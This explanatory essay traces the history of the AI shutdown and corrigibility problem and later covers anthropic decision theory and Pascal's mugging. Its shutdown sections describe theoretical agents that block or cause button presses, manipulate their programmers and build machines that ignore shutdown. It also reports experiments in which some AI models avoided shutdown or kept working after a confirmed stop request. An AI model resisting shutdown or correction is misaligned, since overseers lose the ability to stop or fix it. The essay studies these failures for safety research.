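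The four presented the work at a workshop in Austin, Texas, in January 2015. Three of them, Armstrong, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky, had attended MIRI's workshop in Oxford in November 2013, but the recorded topics of that workshop did not include shutdown.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked for much more than indifference to a detonator. They were thinking of programmers who have given an AI a slightly wrong goal and want to fix it. A corrigible AI would meet at least four criteria:

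1. It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least tells the programmers.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it and shut it down, even when it changes itself or builds new systems.

One obvious approach is to penalize the AI for deception and for blocking the off switch. Soares and colleagues object that the AI would still have an incentive to influence its programmers, so it would search for ways that the penalties didn't cover. Building an AI that does this would be unwise even if the search failed.

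Another approach is to make the AI uncertain about its goal, as in Dewey's work on learning values. But the programmers may be wrong about how it should learn. Suppose they tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and expect to correct it by saying when they are dissatisfied. The AI might study whether opiates or stimulants produce more satisfaction, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

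### A model with two actions

The paper then narrows the question to a single shutdown button. The agent takes a first action *a*₁ from a set A₁. The programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent makes an observation *o* from a set O. A subset of O, called Press, contains the observations that indicate the button was pressed. The agent then takes a second action *a*₂ from a set A₂. Its utility function U(*a*₁, *o*, *a*₂) scores the whole sequence.

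The programmers start with two utility functions. U_N is their first attempt at describing what they want in normal operation, and it may be wrong. U_S rewards shutting down. They want to combine these into a function U that meets five requirements:

1. It gives the agent a reason to shut down after a press.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
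4. It gives the agent a reason to build other agents only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Shutting down after a press then earns a fixed reward, *c*_high, and the agent's behaviour depends on the size of that reward.

Suppose normal operation is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance of a press. For a cost of 1, payable only if nobody presses, the agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. Its expected utilities are:

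| Reward for shutting down (*c*_high) | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

With a reward of 0, the agent spends resources to block the button, and with a reward of 20, it spends them to bring about a press. Soares and colleagues prove that whenever the agent can spend resources to change the chance of a press, it will do so to avoid one if the reward is low enough and to cause one if the reward is high enough. Setting the reward too high may be more dangerous, because an agent that can't reach its own button might deliberately do something harmful to frighten the programmers into pressing it.

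A reward of 10 works here because it equals the value of normal operation, but that value changes as the agent acts and learns. If the agent wins a lottery, it will want to avoid shutdown, and if it loses money, it may want the button pressed.

### The compensated utility function

This is where Armstrong's method comes in. Soares and colleagues adjust the reward for each first action:

U(*a*₁, *o*, *a*₂) = U_N(*a*₁, *o*, *a*₂) if *o* ∉ Press

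U(*a*₁, *o*, *a*₂) = U_S(*a*₁, *o*, *a*₂) + *f*(*a*₁) if *o* ∈ Press

The correction is

*f*(*a*₁) = E[U_N | O ∉ Press; *a*₁] − E[U_S | O ∈ Press; *a*₁]

Here E[…] is the agent's expected utility, given its first action and whether anyone presses the button. The formula has the same form as Armstrong's U(E₀) − U(E₁). Its first term adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press, and its second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. The agent therefore expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button.

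This solves part of the problem. After a press, *f*(*a*₁) is already fixed, so it can't affect the choice of *a*₂, and the agent maximises U_S by shutting down. The agent also won't give up even a little U_N just to change the chance of a press. Before the press, it behaves exactly like a U_N maximiser that believes nobody will press the button. LessWrong readers had come to understand Armstrong's version the same way. This behaviour leads to two serious failures.

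**The agent won't preserve the shutdown mechanism.** Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. Machines that ignore the shutdown button are worth 10 in normal operation but −1,000 under U_S after a press, because they keep running. Machines that obey the button are worth 9.9 in normal operation and 0 under U_S after a press. The correction adds the difference between these two values, so after a press the machines that ignore the button score −1,000 + 1,010 = 10 and the obedient ones score 0 + 9.9 = 9.9. The agent therefore builds the dangerous machines to gain 0.1, however much harm they might cause after a press.

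**The agent tries to control what the button reveals.** Suppose U_N gives the agent 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. But it can build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. An unpressed button then always means heads, so the expected value of U_N without a press is 10. The correction gives the agent 10 on average after a press as well, so it builds the arm. An agent might likewise take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down whenever it loses. If it couldn't reach the button, it might commit itself to doing something destructive after bad luck so that people would shut it down.

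Soares and colleagues thought better reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the coin problem. The problem with the machines seemed harder to them, because the fourth and fifth requirements conflict. An agent can't behave exactly like a U_N maximiser before anyone presses the shutdown button and also spend effort on keeping itself easy to shut down. They also pointed out that nobody had properly defined shutting down. An AI halfway through constructing a building might endanger people if it stopped all its machinery at once, but if it took the building down first, it would have to keep running for days.

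Soares and colleagues wrote that Armstrong's own version avoids the failure with the machines but still leads to bad gambles. *Utility indifference*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, says the version in Armstrong's 2010 report does have this failure, and credits the argument to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein. Both accounts could be right, because Soares and colleagues were referring to a later paper by Armstrong.

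### Can indifference be repaired?

Readers began proposing fixes soon after the 2014 announcement. One suggested basing the compensation on what had actually happened, instead of on an average over all the cases where the button wasn't pressed, so that pressing it after bad luck would no longer make the agent better off. Soares replied that MIRI had found something similar but had not yet written it up, and said he was "a little miffed" that the surprise was spoiled.

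Another participant then found a way to exploit the repaired agent. Suppose the agent has just seen a press, and someone offers it a bet in which it pays 1 unit now and receives 2 if that observation does *not* count as a press. The agent accepts because its compensation depends on an imagined case in which the observation doesn't count. In reality the observation does count, so the agent loses the unit.

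A different repair, *causal indifference*, has the agent calculate as if it could not influence the button. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, trace it to a 2016 proposal by Jessica Taylor. The agent scores each plan twice, once under U_N, imagining that something outside its control has set the button to "not pressed", and once under U_S, imagining that the button has been set to "pressed" in the same way. It picks the plan with the highest total score.

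In the building site example, machines that ignore the button now score 10 − 1,000 = −990 and obedient ones score 9.9 + 0 = 9.9, so the agent builds the obedient machines. The arm also stops being useful, because imagining an unpressed button no longer tells the agent anything about the coin, and it expects 5 from U_N with or without the arm. This improves on the 2015 formula, but the agent still has no reason to keep people informed enough to know when to press the button.

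Carey, of Oxford's statistics department, and Everitt, of DeepMind, also defined a standard for judging such methods, called *shutdown instructability*. It requires an agent to shut down when asked, to make sure that the human asks whenever stopping would be better than going on, and to be safe to stop at any time, so that it can't protect itself by becoming indispensable. They proved that such an agent does no net harm on average, by the human's own values.

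Carey and Everitt found that none of the earlier methods they examined met the standard without strong assumptions. They proposed a new method that does, in which the agent pursues its task subject to all three conditions. But two of the conditions refer to the human's true utility function, and if designers could write that down, they would have much less need for a shutdown button. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this difficulty, which makes their method more useful as a target than as a design.

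### The 2016 result on interruption

In 2016, Armstrong and Laurent Orseau studied the narrower question of whether an agent that learns from rewards would learn to avoid interruptions. The answer depends on the learning method, for reasons given on Arbital.

Suppose a robot can reach a reward of 10 through a corridor in which someone stops it half the time, or a reward of 7 by another route. A learning method called Q-learning values each position by the best reward that could follow from it, so it values the corridor at 10 and the robot still goes that way despite the interruptions. Another method, Sarsa, learns from what actually happens, so it may value the corridor at 5 and send the robot the other way. Orseau and Armstrong showed that a simple change to Sarsa stops interruptions from affecting what it learns.

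The agents in the paper can't rewrite themselves and don't account for the fact that being switched off would stop them from achieving their goals, but some news reports treated its result as a general solution to building off switches into AI. Q-learning is easy to interrupt because it doesn't take interruptions into account, and a more capable AI probably would.

### Is the problem still open?

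MIRI still treated corrigibility as an open problem in 2025. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts the search for a solution. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a LessWrong post, reproduces much of this material, including MIRI's statement that it ran workshops with a variety of mathematicians and "nobody came up with a really good idea".

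One reader disagreed. He had worked out his own solution, then found it was very close to Armstrong's indifference with a known fix for the coin problem. In his example, a man called Bob is walking to Tower Bridge and might at any moment be told to go to St Paul's Cathedral instead. If a payment always makes up for the difference in travel time, Bob has no reason to interfere with the instruction. But the reader granted that Bob also wouldn't spend one extra second on a route that kept both destinations close. So the solution works if the agent only has to switch goals without resisting, but it doesn't meet MIRI's fourth requirement, that the agent prepare for the switch and make its successors do so too.

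Other researchers have claimed more complete solutions. Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes a safety layer for utility maximisers and proves that it works under stated conditions. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a way to change any goal so that an agent accepts updates to it. According to the paper, the method meets four of the five 2015 requirements, and an extension deals with the one about new agents.

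*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead proves that no single reward function can guarantee all five requirements across situations that give the agent two particular options. One is to switch itself off and receive no reward afterwards. The other is to tamper with its reward so that it always receives more than twice the most it could otherwise get in a step. This doesn't rule out every solution, and the paper proposes separating the rewards for safety from the reward for the task and putting safety first.

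Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved a more general version of the original worry. An agent that meets some ordinary-looking conditions of rationality will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of its shutdown button, even when this means sacrificing something else it values. He proposed dropping one of those conditions, so that the agent has no preference between earlier and later shutdown but still prefers better results to worse ones for any given shutdown time. In 2026, Cullen and colleagues used this approach to train simple agents to collect coins on a grid.

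In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that this remedy makes an agent give up too much. The trained agent chooses at random between a short game and a long one, even when pressing a button for the long game would give it time to collect far more coins. The loss has no upper limit, because one can always add more coins to the long game.

Thorstad also doubts the theorems show that shutdown is difficult in the cases that matter most. He argues that an emphatic request to stop is evidence that something terrible may be about to happen, and that an agent with any concern for people should take it into account. He compares this with his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. This is a good reply if the agent's goals are only slightly wrong, but an agent like the one that drugs people could understand the request perfectly and still see no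 reason to obey. The disagreement is more about how badly an AI's goals are likely to go wrong than about the mathematics.

### Do current AI systems resist shutdown?

Some AI models avoid shutdown in tests, though how often depends heavily on the instructions. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the instructions told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the models were told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

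Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in the three models they tested, which suggests that the models had been confused about what people wanted. A member of Palisade Research, which had run the original experiment, replied on LessWrong that confusion couldn't explain everything. Resistance had become more common when Palisade moved the instruction to allow shutdown from the user's message to the developer's, which models are supposed to give more weight.

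In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of tasks and shutdown requests. They inserted requests to stop into recordings of AI agents doing programming work, and gave each model a way to check that a request was genuine. Across 63,000 trials, the seven models failed to comply between 0.8% and 3.6% of the time, depending on the kind of work. The highest rate for a single model was 11.7%, from the open model Qwen 3.8 27B on one set of tasks. Some models continued even after confirming that the request was genuine, and wrote that they wanted to finish the job.

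When the models had no way to check, non-compliance was usually higher, reaching 47.5% for Qwen and 23% for Anthropic's Fable 5 on the same tasks. Some of the most compliant models also stopped for unauthorised requests. The 2015 model leaves out this difficulty because its agent always observes whether the programmers have pressed the button.

A model that keeps working in order to finish its task looks a little like Omohundro's chess robot. But a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, and today's language models are not the expected-utility maximisers of the theory. A critic commenting on the LessWrong post complained that people who share MIRI's view count such behaviour as confirmation, then dismiss simpler explanations by saying the theory is about superintelligence. The complaint is fair for these experiments, which show that developers need to test shutdown in many settings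 but are weak evidence for or against the argument about much more capable systems.

### Who contributed what?

Armstrong contributed the central technique. Arbital calls his report the first technical proposal for solving the shutdown problem or any other part of corrigibility. This is generous, since Arbital presents MIRI's side of the subject and explains why the proposal fails. Carey and Everitt also start their history of the algorithms with his report.

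MIRI's researchers broadened the subject from a device for destroying a hostile AI to a list of properties that any correctable AI should have. The two-action model and the proofs of failure appeared in a joint paper, so credit for them can't be divided exactly, but three of the paper's four authors worked at MIRI, which also funded the research. The 2015 list of requirements has probably had more lasting influence than the compensated formula, because later researchers still measure their proposals against the list.

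The claim that people often leave out Armstrong's name has some support. A researcher commenting on a philosopher's draft about corrigibility asked for Armstrong's name to be added to the reference for the 2015 paper, noting that he had come up with indifference. In MIRI's 2025 retelling, "we (in our jobs at MIRI)" took the problem to outside researchers. Neither Armstrong nor FHI appears in the main text, where an imaginary computer scientist proposes balancing the two utility functions.

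But these are only two examples, and others do name him. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists all four authors when it describes the problem as unsolved. The usual short citation, "Soares et al.", also leaves out Yudkowsky and Fallenstein. The paper puts Armstrong last, while FHI's listing puts him third, ahead of Yudkowsky. The paper's references may have done more to obscure his part. For indifference, they cite a forthcoming article of his but not the 2010 report in which he had published the method.

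## How did Oxford and LessWrong exchange ideas about observers and decisions?

Armstrong also drew on LessWrong for his work on *anthropic reasoning*, which accounts for the fact that you could only observe a world containing observers. Bostrom wrote his doctoral thesis on this subject and published a book about it, *Anthropic Bias*, in 2002, three years before he founded FHI. LessWrong users used his puzzles to argue for a new theory of decisions, and Armstrong turned part of that theory into an Oxford paper.

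### Two ways of counting observers

The *self-sampling assumption* (SSA) is that, other things being equal, you should reason as if you were randomly selected from all the observers in your reference class who actually exist, past, present or future. The reference class is the group of observers who count as relevantly like you, and it is often unclear who belongs in it.

Bostrom stated the *self-indication assumption* (SIA) as the claim that your existence is a reason to favour hypotheses with many observers over those with few. In *Anthropic decision theory*, Armstrong (2011) used the name for the two assumptions combined, which means reasoning as if you were randomly selected from all *possible* observers. He noted that this usage was becoming general.

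The standard test case is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga discussed in a 2000 paper. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday, then put her back to sleep. If the coin landed heads, they never wake her again. If it landed tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her on Tuesday. They never tell her what day it is. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

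| Where Beauty might be | Probability under SSA | Probability under SIA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads, Monday | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails, Monday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails, Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Under SSA, she learns nothing from waking up, because she knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once. The probability of heads stays at 1/2, and the other half is split between the two tails awakenings. Under SIA, she treats the three possible awakenings as equally likely, so the probability of heads is 1/3.

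Repeating the experiment doesn't settle whether the answer is 1/3 or 1/2, because that depends on whether you count awakenings or tosses. Over a million tosses, about a third of all awakenings follow heads, while about half of the tosses land heads.

Bostrom had found awkward consequences of both SIA and SSA. In his presumptuous philosopher story, physicists are about to test two theories, one of which implies vastly more observers than the other. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them the test is unnecessary, because the theory with more observers is almost certainly true. In another story, Adam and Eve accept SSA. They will have trillions of trillions of descendants if they conceive, and it would then be an extraordinary coincidence for them to be the first two people. They conclude that they will almost certainly not conceive, whatever they do. The Doomsday argument uses the same reasoning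 to predict that humanity will probably die out fairly soon, since otherwise we would be unusually early in human history.

### Dai's updateless theory

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, thought it might be possible to do without these assumptions. In the mailing-list discussion *no need for anthropic reasoning*, Dai (2001) called the choice of reference class a serious problem and suggested that you could instead consider what would happen if every instance of you made the same decision.

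He developed the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which he posted on LessWrong on 13 August 2009, according to *Timeline of decision theory*. The theory later became known as *updateless decision theory* (UDT). Dai imagined an AI choosing what its own decision algorithm will return when it receives a given input. The same algorithm might be running in several places, for example in copies of the AI or in someone's simulation of it. The AI considers every possible world *w* in which its choice makes a difference, and picks the output *Y* with the highest value of

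EU(*Y*) = Σ P(*w*) × U(*w* if the algorithm returns *Y*)

In Dai's theory, P(*w*) stays at its original value, whereas an ordinary agent would first rule out the worlds that conflict with what it has seen and raise the probabilities of the rest.

The AI can still take evidence into account, because it can choose a different output for each input. Dai's example is an AI that predicts the colour of balls drawn from an urn with five red and five white ones. The policy with the best average score is to give the proportion of red balls still in the urn, so after one red ball is drawn its answer is 4/9, the same as ordinary updating gives.

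The answers differ in a problem called *counterfactual mugging*, which Vladimir Nesov had introduced on LessWrong that March. Omega, an extremely good predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. An updateless agent pays even after seeing heads, when paying just costs it $100.

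Dai left two large problems open: how an agent should reason about mathematical facts it has not yet worked out, and how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

In *Torture vs dust vs the presumptuous philosopher*, Dai wrote that puzzles about observers had led him to his decision theory. He extended Bostrom's story so that the physicists' test costs a dollar, but if they skip it and the theory with fewer observers is true, a power plant based on the other theory will blow up and kill someone. An updateless agent still gives each theory a probability of 50%. But the larger universe has about a trillion times as many people making the same choice, so skipping the test saves about a trillion dollars there for every life lost in the smaller one. The agent must then weigh many small savings against a death. Dai concluded that his theory "converts anthropic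 reasoning problems into ethical problems".

### Psy-Kosh's marbles

In September 2009 Yudkowsky posted a dilemma that seemed to show that updating on one's own situation was a mistake. If a coin lands heads, an experimenter creates 18 copies of you in green rooms and 2 in red rooms. If it lands tails, there are 2 in green rooms and 18 in red. You wake up in a green room, so heads now seems 90% likely. The experimenter asks the copies in green rooms whether to give $1 to each of them and take $3 from each copy in a red room, and does so if they all agree. You care about all the copies equally.

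The deal gains 18 − 6 = $12 after heads and loses 54 − 2 = $52 after tails. Its expected value is

- before you wake: 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × (−52) = −$20
- after you see green: 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × (−52) = +$5.60

So you would want your copies to refuse, but each copy in a green room would want to accept. You could predict this change of mind, because you knew that some copies would see green. Yudkowsky argued that an agent able to rewrite itself would therefore stop updating on this kind of evidence.

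A commenter called Psy-Kosh showed that the dilemma didn't need copies. Suppose twenty people each draw a marble from a bucket containing either 18 green marbles and 2 red ones or 2 green and 18 red, and everyone with a green marble gets the offer. The arithmetic is the same, but the evidence is now just the colour of a marble. If the dilemma were an argument against updating on one's own existence, it would also be an argument against updating on a marble's colour. Yudkowsky said in a note added to his post that Psy-Kosh had converted the dilemma into a non-anthropic problem.

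Bostrom had suggested to Yudkowsky in conversation that each person should take only a share of the responsibility for a joint decision. I think this is the solution, though Yudkowsky reported that his first reaction to it was "Ewwww". After heads, 18 people make the decision, so each is responsible for 1/18 of the $12 gain. After tails, two people make it, so each is responsible for half of the $52 loss. The expected value for someone who sees green is then 0.9 × 12/18 − 0.1 × 52/2 = −$2, so they refuse, as they would have wanted to beforehand. The 90% was correct, and the mistake was for each person to count the whole result as their own.

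### Armstrong asks what to do

Armstrong tried other approaches before adopting Dai's. He had been "a great believer" in the method that the statistician Radford Neal proposed in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). In this method, you update on everything you know, including every detail of your memories, but not on which person you are.

Armstrong gave it up because it can make an agent's beliefs change in a predictable way. Suppose identical copies are each about to toss a coin twenty times. Before the tosses, they have no reason to think there are many copies. Afterwards, each remembers one of about a million possible sequences, and someone with exactly those memories is more likely to exist if there are many copies. So they know in advance that, whatever the coins show, they will come to think it more likely that there are many copies.

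In a later LessWrong post, Armstrong wrote that he had spent three weeks looking for a new theory and had "come full circle", because Dai's theory already contained what he was looking for. His 2011 paper presents that part of Dai's theory as *anthropic decision theory* (ADT), which deals only with how agents should act, not with which probabilities are correct.

Suppose a coin toss creates one copy of a person if it lands heads and two if it lands tails, all in identical rooms. Each copy can pay £*x* for a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Since the copies are identical, either all of them buy or none do. Total utilitarian copies add up everyone's gains, and average utilitarian copies divide that total by the number of copies.

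| What the copies care about | Result after heads | Result after tails | Expected utility of buying | They buy if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total utility | −*x* | 2(1 − *x*) | ½(−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 1.5*x* | *x* < 2/3 |
| Average utility | −*x* | 1 − *x* | ½(−*x*) + ½(1 − *x*) = 0.5 − *x* | *x* < 1/2 |

At a price of 60p, buying is worth 10p to the total utilitarians and −10p to the average utilitarians. The total utilitarians bet as if they accepted SIA and thought tails had a probability of 2/3, while the average utilitarians bet as if they accepted SSA and thought it was 1/2. But the calculation uses a 50% chance of tails for both groups, so they differ only in their values.

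Armstrong's general rule is that an agent should find all the decisions correlated with its own and act as if it controlled them all, using the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds. He supports this with a principle of consistency, under which an agent would never give up anything to change the decision of a copy with the same knowledge and preferences. He adds that identical agents should decide as if they were a single agent controlling all their choices.

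He also generalised Bostrom's point about responsibility. A total utilitarian copy who accepts SIA and counts only her own purchase expects ⅔(1 − *x*) − ⅓*x* = ⅔ − *x*, so she buys below 2/3. One who accepts SSA and counts every copy's purchase also buys below 2/3, as the sum in the table shows. They assign different probabilities to tails but always make the same decision. A copy who both accepts SIA and counts every purchase expects ⅔ × 2(1 − *x*) − ⅓*x*, so she will pay up to 80p. She has counted the extra copy twice, which is the same mistake as in the green rooms example.

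This theory also makes the presumptuous philosopher look less strange. A selfish philosopher bets at even odds because he gains nothing when his counterparts win. A total utilitarian accepts enormous odds in favour of the larger universe because, if he is right, a huge number of philosophers win the same bet.

Armstrong treats the Doomsday argument in a similar way. In his kind of example, an average utilitarian is offered £1 if humanity survives a danger, or £1 if some unrelated event happens, and each has a 50% chance. If survival makes the total number of people who ever live ten times larger, she values the second offer 5.5 times as much as the first. This is because a pound raises average utility more when there are fewer people, though her preference may make her seem to expect doom.

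### What Armstrong took from LessWrong

Armstrong and Dai had both attended the Singularity Institute's decision theory workshop in March 2010. In 2011 Armstrong thanked Dai, Yudkowsky and Shulman in his paper, along with his Oxford colleagues Bostrom, Sandberg and Ord. He presented a near-final version on LessWrong on 1 November 2011, in *Anthropic decision theory I*, where he also thanked Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute.

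FHI later published Armstrong's anthropic decision theory as a technical report. In *Publication of "Anthropic Decision Theory"*, Armstrong told LessWrong readers that the report was "based on posts here on Less Wrong". He described his theory as "basically a piece of UDT" that needed fewer and more natural assumptions. Dai thought his own contribution began earlier, and suggested in a comment that Armstrong cite his 2001 mailing-list post. The idea in that post is very close to Armstrong's principle that identical agents should decide as if they were one.

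Armstrong mainly contributed the argument from simple principles and the account of how different kinds of altruism lead to different bets. He also wrote a paper that philosophers could cite. A participant in the discussion of the FHI report said that updateless decision theory still had no full write-up, which he blamed partly on himself and partly on Dai's reluctance to publish.

Dai took some of his problems from Bostrom. Before LessWrong existed, he discussed the presumptuous philosopher thought experiment on the mailing list, citing Bostrom's thesis. Bostrom's puzzles therefore helped produce a theory outside the university, and Armstrong brought that theory to the institute Bostrom had since founded.

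### Does knowing what to do settle what to believe?

A reader pointed out to Armstrong that advice about bets doesn't answer Beauty's original question, which was about a probability. Armstrong replied that if people with different odds always make the same decisions, it is a mistake to talk about the "real" odds. This reply is convincing only if beliefs have no purpose apart from guiding action, because someone may want to know how the coin landed even if the answer affects no decision.

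*In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a later online essay, argues that SIA and one version of SSA are justified as theories of belief regardless of how well they work with a theory of decisions. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent treats its own choice as evidence about everything else, including what its copies will do. An altruistic agent that combines EDT with SIA makes the 80p mistake.

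*A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) presents a more formal problem for such agents. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable individually but that together guarantee a loss. A defender of updating can agree that losing money is bad but deny that it shows anything about the coin. One reader replied to the defence of EDT that an agent who foresaw such conflicts with its future self should make itself updateless if it could. The reader expected most agents to descend from ones that had done so. That prediction may be good, but it doesn't show that updateless agents have more accurate beliefs.

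An agent may also be able to find the best policy without giving up probabilities. *Causal decision theory* counts only what an agent's own choice causes. Combined with SIA, it gives the correct price of 2/3 in the total utilitarian coupon case, because each copy counts only her own purchase. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines more generally whether a suitable theory of belief can make causal decision theory match the policy that is best to choose in advance.

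Critics also object that a good policy can require an irrational act. Yudkowsky and Soares developed a close relative of UDT called functional decision theory. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a philosopher's critique, discusses a case with two transparent boxes. The first always contains $1,000. The second contains $1 million only if a predictor expected you to take that box and leave the $1,000. Whatever you see in the boxes, taking both leaves you $1,000 richer than taking only the second. People disposed to take only the second box usually end up much richer, but according to the critique this does not make their choice rational.

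Defenders reply that ordinary theories are unstable. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that agents following causal or evidential decision theory refuse to pay Omega in the counterfactual mugging, but would have agreed to pay if asked before the coin toss. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests treating payment as cooperation with your past self, which leads to the same actions without revising the theory of rational choice. The two sides mostly agree about what each policy earns, but disagree about whether "rational" describes a policy or a single choice made with the information available at the time.

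Other objections are specific to Armstrong's version. His principles of consistency don't cover selfish copies, because the copies want different things. He therefore adds a principle that agents should make the same decision in any two situations with the same options, probabilities and payoffs. Under this principle, selfish copies act like average utilitarians and pay up to 50p. But a believer in SIA can deny that the situations are the same, since a selfish copy is also uncertain which copy she is.

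Dai raised a related problem. Armstrong's argument seems to imply that a selfish copy should still value a bet on heads at 50p after learning that she is in Room 1, where a copy appears however the coin lands. Dai pointed out that someone could exploit a copy who valued the bet at 50p both before and after learning her room number, and guarantee that she lost money. He was unsure whether such selfish preferences made sense for beings that can be copied.

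Correlated decisions are also hard to identify when agents are merely similar. Armstrong considers two total utilitarian copies, one of whom dislikes trading and loses an extra 5p if she buys. At a price of 60p, both do well by assuming they will act alike, so both buy and the assumption comes true. At 66p, the same assumption leads one to buy and the other to refuse, so it is false. He left uncertain correlations, which most real people face, for later work.

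Both the probabilities and the decisions remain disputed. *UDT can learn anthropic probabilities* argues that an updateless agent could use evidence to learn whether SSA or SIA holds, so there may be a correct answer. By contrast, the LessWrong post *Anthropical Paradoxes are Paradoxes of Probability Theory* (Ape in the coat, 2023) holds that there is nothing special about anthropics and treats Psy-Kosh's problem as a puzzle about ordinary probability. *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropics* goes further and argues that the kind of anthropic reasoning Bostrom popularized is incoherent.

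### Pascal's mugging

Armstrong defended the altruistic philosopher's huge bets as no odder than other cases in which an agent multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous utility. Yudkowsky had already given an odd example of such a case in *Pascal's Mugging*, which he posted on Overcoming Bias in October 2007. In it, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if refused.

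The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes, and 3^^^^3 is far larger. The name "Pascal's mugging" refers to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it worth believing in God. Yudkowsky's number is finite, so objections to infinite values don't apply.

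Yudkowsky argues that even an absurdly small probability may not offset the size of the mugger's threat. He uses *Solomonoff induction*, a formal version of the rule that simpler explanations are more likely. It gives a hypothesis a probability of about 2^(−*K*), where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. If describing the mugger's story takes 1,000 bits, its probability is about 1 in 10^301, but multiplying 3^^^^3 by that probability hardly reduces the number. Because a short program can specify a gigantic number, the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks.

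Yudkowsky said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay. He worried that an AI following the calculation would let such possibilities override everything else. He considered penalising hypotheses that require a lot of computation, but this would also favour the idea that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop. He had discussed a version of the problem in 2006 with Nick Hay, Peter de Blanc and Marcello Herreshoff. He had found no satisfactory solution, so he invited any analytic philosophers reading the blog to try.

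Bostrom took up the problem but didn't solve it. In *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a three-page dialogue in the journal *Analysis*, a mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to talk Pascal out of his wallet. He first promises to return the next day with a multiple of its contents. Pascal refuses, since the more the mugger promises, the less likely he is to deliver. The mugger then claims magical powers, and gets Pascal to admit a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that he has them and will keep any promise he makes, however generous. Only then does he offer 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so his expected gain is

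1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion − 1 = 99 happy days

He hands it over.

Bostrom replaced the threat with an offer, and left out AI, Solomonoff induction and the arrow notation. He also made Pascal's assumptions explicit. Pascal's utility has no upper limit, he values each extra happy day equally, and he accepts neither risk aversion nor discounting of the future. This makes it easier to see which assumptions one might reject. If Pascal's utility could never exceed one quadrillion happy days, for example, the offer would be worth at most a tenth of a day to him and he would keep his wallet. But near such a limit, saving any number of further lives would count for almost nothing.

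Bostrom's version is clearer, but it leaves out an important part of Yudkowsky's argument. Bostrom's Pascal loses partly because he agrees to a single probability for every possible promise, when he could have insisted that larger promises are less likely to be kept. Yudkowsky uses Solomonoff induction to explain that this defence may fail because the probability might not fall fast enough to offset the larger promises.

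In a comment on the original Pascal's mugging post, Robin Hanson suggested that if a vast number of people exist, very few of them can be in a position to decide the fate of all the others. The chance that you are one of those few should therefore shrink roughly in proportion to the number of people at stake, which cancels out the size of the threat. This *leverage penalty* is an argument about which observer you are likely to be. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that the penalty could lead someone to dismiss such a situation even when the evidence made it worth taking seriously.

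In a footnote, Bostrom credited Yudkowsky with naming the problem, cited the blog post, and said that various people had been discussing related scenarios informally. The footnote is accurate but understates the post, which also contained the argument.

Later philosophers have mostly built on Bostrom's dialogue. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues the story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his estimates of expected utility. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* removes the magic. Its mugger asks for a pint in a pub and appeals to the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect humanity's long-term future. The paper credits Bostrom with its structure and Yudkowsky with the name.

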